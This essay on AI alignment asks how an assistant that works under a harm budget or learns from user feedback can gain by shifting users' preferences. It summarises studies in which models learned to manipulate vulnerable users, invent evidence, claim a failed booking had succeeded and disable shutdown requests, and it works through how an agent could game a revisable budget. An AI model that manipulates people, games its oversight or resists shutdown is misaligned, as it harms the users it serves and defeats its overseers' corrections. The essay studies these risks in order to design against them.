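In the first example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

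In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates seeing more at 100. Suppose the system adds up his ratings as he gives them. Over two steps, showing him the theories gives a total of −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting him becomes the better policy by this measure.

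Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of standards. If influence eventually raises the person's average rating, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to use it. A lifetime budget encourages very long plans. But short plans can favor clickbait, which brings an immediate reward before the loss of trust that follows.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

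| Objective | Whose ratings count | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for anything better than that, and may still influence people |
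| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Leaves him alone | Allows clickbait and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose the right version |
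| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as having no AI. Of the policies it accepts, it picks one that none of the others improves on for some versions without being worse for others. All eight objectives either permit unwanted influence in some cases or are too cautious to be much use. Even the person's initial wishes can be a poor guide. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that follows his initial wishes pushes him into it and keeps him there.

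It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which influence is good. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same ratings as Bob. She is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, yet the two problems are mathematically identical. An agent that sees only the weight fall might likewise be unable to distinguish helping Hanna regain her confidence from talking her out of justified caution.

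In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond to this kind of problem by proposing to control how preferences change. They want people's values to develop coherently, on good information, without manipulation, and in ways people endorse on reflection. This seems a better aim than satisfying whichever preferences people have today, but the paper reports no experiments, and someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation.

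There is evidence that asking about a preference can help create it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Asking Hanna how vulnerable she feels could likewise influence her answer.

### Whose standard sets the price of harm?

Carroll and colleagues write about rewards, so applying their result to a limit on harm is a further inference. But the same difficulty arises, because someone has to decide how many units of the budget each answer uses.

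Suppose the assistant often encourages Hanna, who is 29, to confide in it rather than in her sister. At 28 she would have counted each answer that does this as 2 units of harm. Now, after months of these conversations, she counts it as half a unit. At 31, when she and her sister no longer speak, she will count it as 4 units. If 40 units remain in the budget, the assistant could give 20 more of these answers by her standard at 28, 80 by her present standard and 10 by her standard at 31.

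If her present standard determines how much a harm counts against the budget, the assistant gains from every reply that makes harm bother her less. Using her standard at 28 removes that gain but ignores what she has learned since. Her standard at 31 is the best informed, but nobody knows it when the assistant answers, and the assistant has two years to influence how she will look back. Medical ethics has a similar dispute over whether a patient's earlier or later wishes should prevail, but a doctor rarely has this much influence over what the patient will later want.

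Some harms depend little on Hanna's opinion, such as lost sleep, debt or a missed medical appointment. The operator can estimate these from evidence about people in similar situations. For the rest, it could use the higher of her earlier and present ratings of the harm until something other than her conversations with the assistant supports the lower one, such as a nursing qualification for questions about drugs. This rule is cautious in the same way as ParetoUD, and it will sometimes hold Hanna to a view that she has sensibly abandoned.

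### Do models learn to influence people?

The clearest evidence of this risk is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on approval from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, it soon learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users would reward it. When only 2% of users were open to such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

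A revisable harm budget is worrying because the assistant could gain the most by reclassifying the most vulnerable users. If a user has a vulnerability weight of 4 and 40 units left, the assistant can give ten answers. If it talked the weight down to 1, it could give 40 answers.

The users were simulated, and the researchers say some of the feedback was unrealistic. Training on conversations of up to ten steps became unstable and produced little more harmful behaviour than training on one or two steps. The study therefore gives no evidence that models learn to influence someone slowly over months.

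Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models for persuasion alone. Two small models played prosecutors and used evidence from historical London trials to try to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. With a sceptical juror, training raised the smaller model's average effect on the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means certain of guilt. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions. An assistant trained this way might give Hanna false reassurance without being able to tell that it was false.

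Real people can also be influenced, but how much depends on the subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a version that had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read information cards instead.

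On investing, both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did, and more people staked bonus money on their choice. On health supplements, only the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards. On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it, but using them more often did not consistently make it more persuasive. Each participant had only one low-stakes conversation, so the results are weak evidence of how years of advice would affect someone in distress.

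### Taking the weight out of the agent's hands

The operator could have a separate system set the weight, so that the assistant can't edit it or classify Hanna itself. That would be enough for the robot with the wristbands, but the assistant could still influence what Hanna tells the separate system.

If the separate system is an AI that reads her conversations, the assistant may influence it too. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to persuade one AI listener and found that the model also became more persuasive to listeners it had not trained with. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one AI agent moved another that was playing a human character towards more extreme beliefs over 30-turn conversations.

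Outside judges can also make influence harder to see. Williams and colleagues trained a model to help users book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. A separate system should therefore require evidence from outside the conversation before it lowers a weight, although it can raise one based only on what Hanna says.

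Another remedy is to ensure that the agent gains nothing from a change in classification. Removing a direct bonus is not enough, because the agent would still gain from the extra answers that follow. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this for the robot by making its reward for serving drinks depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot then does best to give wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

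For Hanna, the operator would use the weight she would have had with a neutral assistant. If that weight is 1, persuading her to accept a weight of one half wastes 5 units and leaves only 35 answers. If she has qualified as a nurse, her weight for questions about drugs falls without any persuasion. But while a guest's age can be checked from identification, there is no way to check how Hanna would feel after a year with a different assistant. Under this rule, the assistant also gets no credit for helping her recover.

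### Compensating the agent

A third approach pays the agent for what a revision takes away and charges it for what a revision adds. Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction, in simplified form, is

C = V_old − V_new

where V_old is the reward the agent could still expect under the old rule when the change comes, and V_new is what it expects under the new one. Suppose each answer earns 1 point. If the assistant has 40 units and the weight doubles, it can give only 20 more answers, so it receives 20 points in compensation. If it spends 5 units persuading Hanna to accept half the weight, it can give 70 answers but loses 35 points, which leaves it with 35 points instead of 40. It no longer gains from persuading her, from hiding her crisis or from using up its units beforehand.

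The drawback is that the agent behaves as if no change were coming. It has no reason to save units for a likely crisis, so the operator must hold back a reserve. It also has no reason to help the operator discover that Hanna is unwell.

Compensation is also easy to get wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines it for an AI system with a shutdown button. In one version, the system may still have reason to avoid situations where someone could press the button. In another, it is exactly indifferent, so its choice is often undefined.

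*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows why simple rewards and penalties don't solve this. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. The agent detours to disable the requests if the designer forbids it to refuse them, and goes back to trigger a request if the designer rewards it for accepting. A bonus for accepting a tighter budget could similarly reward an assistant for making Hanna seem to be in crisis.

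Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse a change without penalty, then scores each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. The agent gains nothing by going out of its way to block a change, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing. This worked in simple grid worlds, and a version written into prompts made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. But the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking a change when doing so takes no extra effort. This is often the case in a conversation, where the assistant can change the subject when Hanna mentions that she has stopped sleeping.

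### Smoothing a scheduled change

If a weight falls from 2 to 1 on Hanna's eighteenth birthday, an assistant can get twice as many answers from each unit of its harm budget by telling her the day before to ask again tomorrow. Only the assistant benefits from the delay. If the weight instead falls by 0.1 a month over ten months, waiting a day gains the assistant almost nothing.

Raising the weight gradually works less well against an agent that plans further ahead. If the weight rises from 1 to 2, an answer still uses the least budget before the rise begins, so the agent does best to use its 40 units then. A limit of 4 units a week would prevent this, because the agent could use only 4 units in the last week at the old weight. The limit also helps with a crisis, where the weight can't be raised gradually beforehand because the date isn't known.

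### Charging for influence

Finally, the operator could count influence itself as harm and charge it to the budget. With 40 units left, a charge of more than 20 units leaves the agent worse off if it persuades Hanna to accept half the weight. With 90 units left, the charge has to exceed 45, so a fixed charge would deter influence least at the start of the relationship.

The operator also has to detect the influence. Suppose it cancels the whole remaining budget whenever it catches the assistant trying to influence the person. An attempt that uses 5 units still allows 70 answers if nobody notices, so the assistant gains on average unless the operator catches more than 43% of attempts. The operator can't deter attempts by deducting more, because the assistant has only 40 units to lose.

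Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 points during training for each kind of manipulative or dishonest tactic a model used in a game. This cut the number of these tactics by about 55%, but the models then gained much less persuasive power. Most of the improvement came from the models putting less pressure on the juror, while false or distorted claims were harder to remove. Models trained to recognise invented evidence learned to do so almost perfectly, but the training hardly changed how often they used manipulative or dishonest tactics.

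A charge for particular tactics will miss influence that works without them, but charging for any change in Hanna's beliefs would also penalise an assistant for persuading her to see a doctor. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person changes to how she would have changed if the AI had done nothing, but this definition covers both good and bad influence.

If the agent has hurt Hanna by manipulating her, that harm belongs on her record. Any further penalty should reduce the agent's reward in training, not her budget, because if the operator cancels her 40 units to punish the agent, Hanna can't get an answer the next night.
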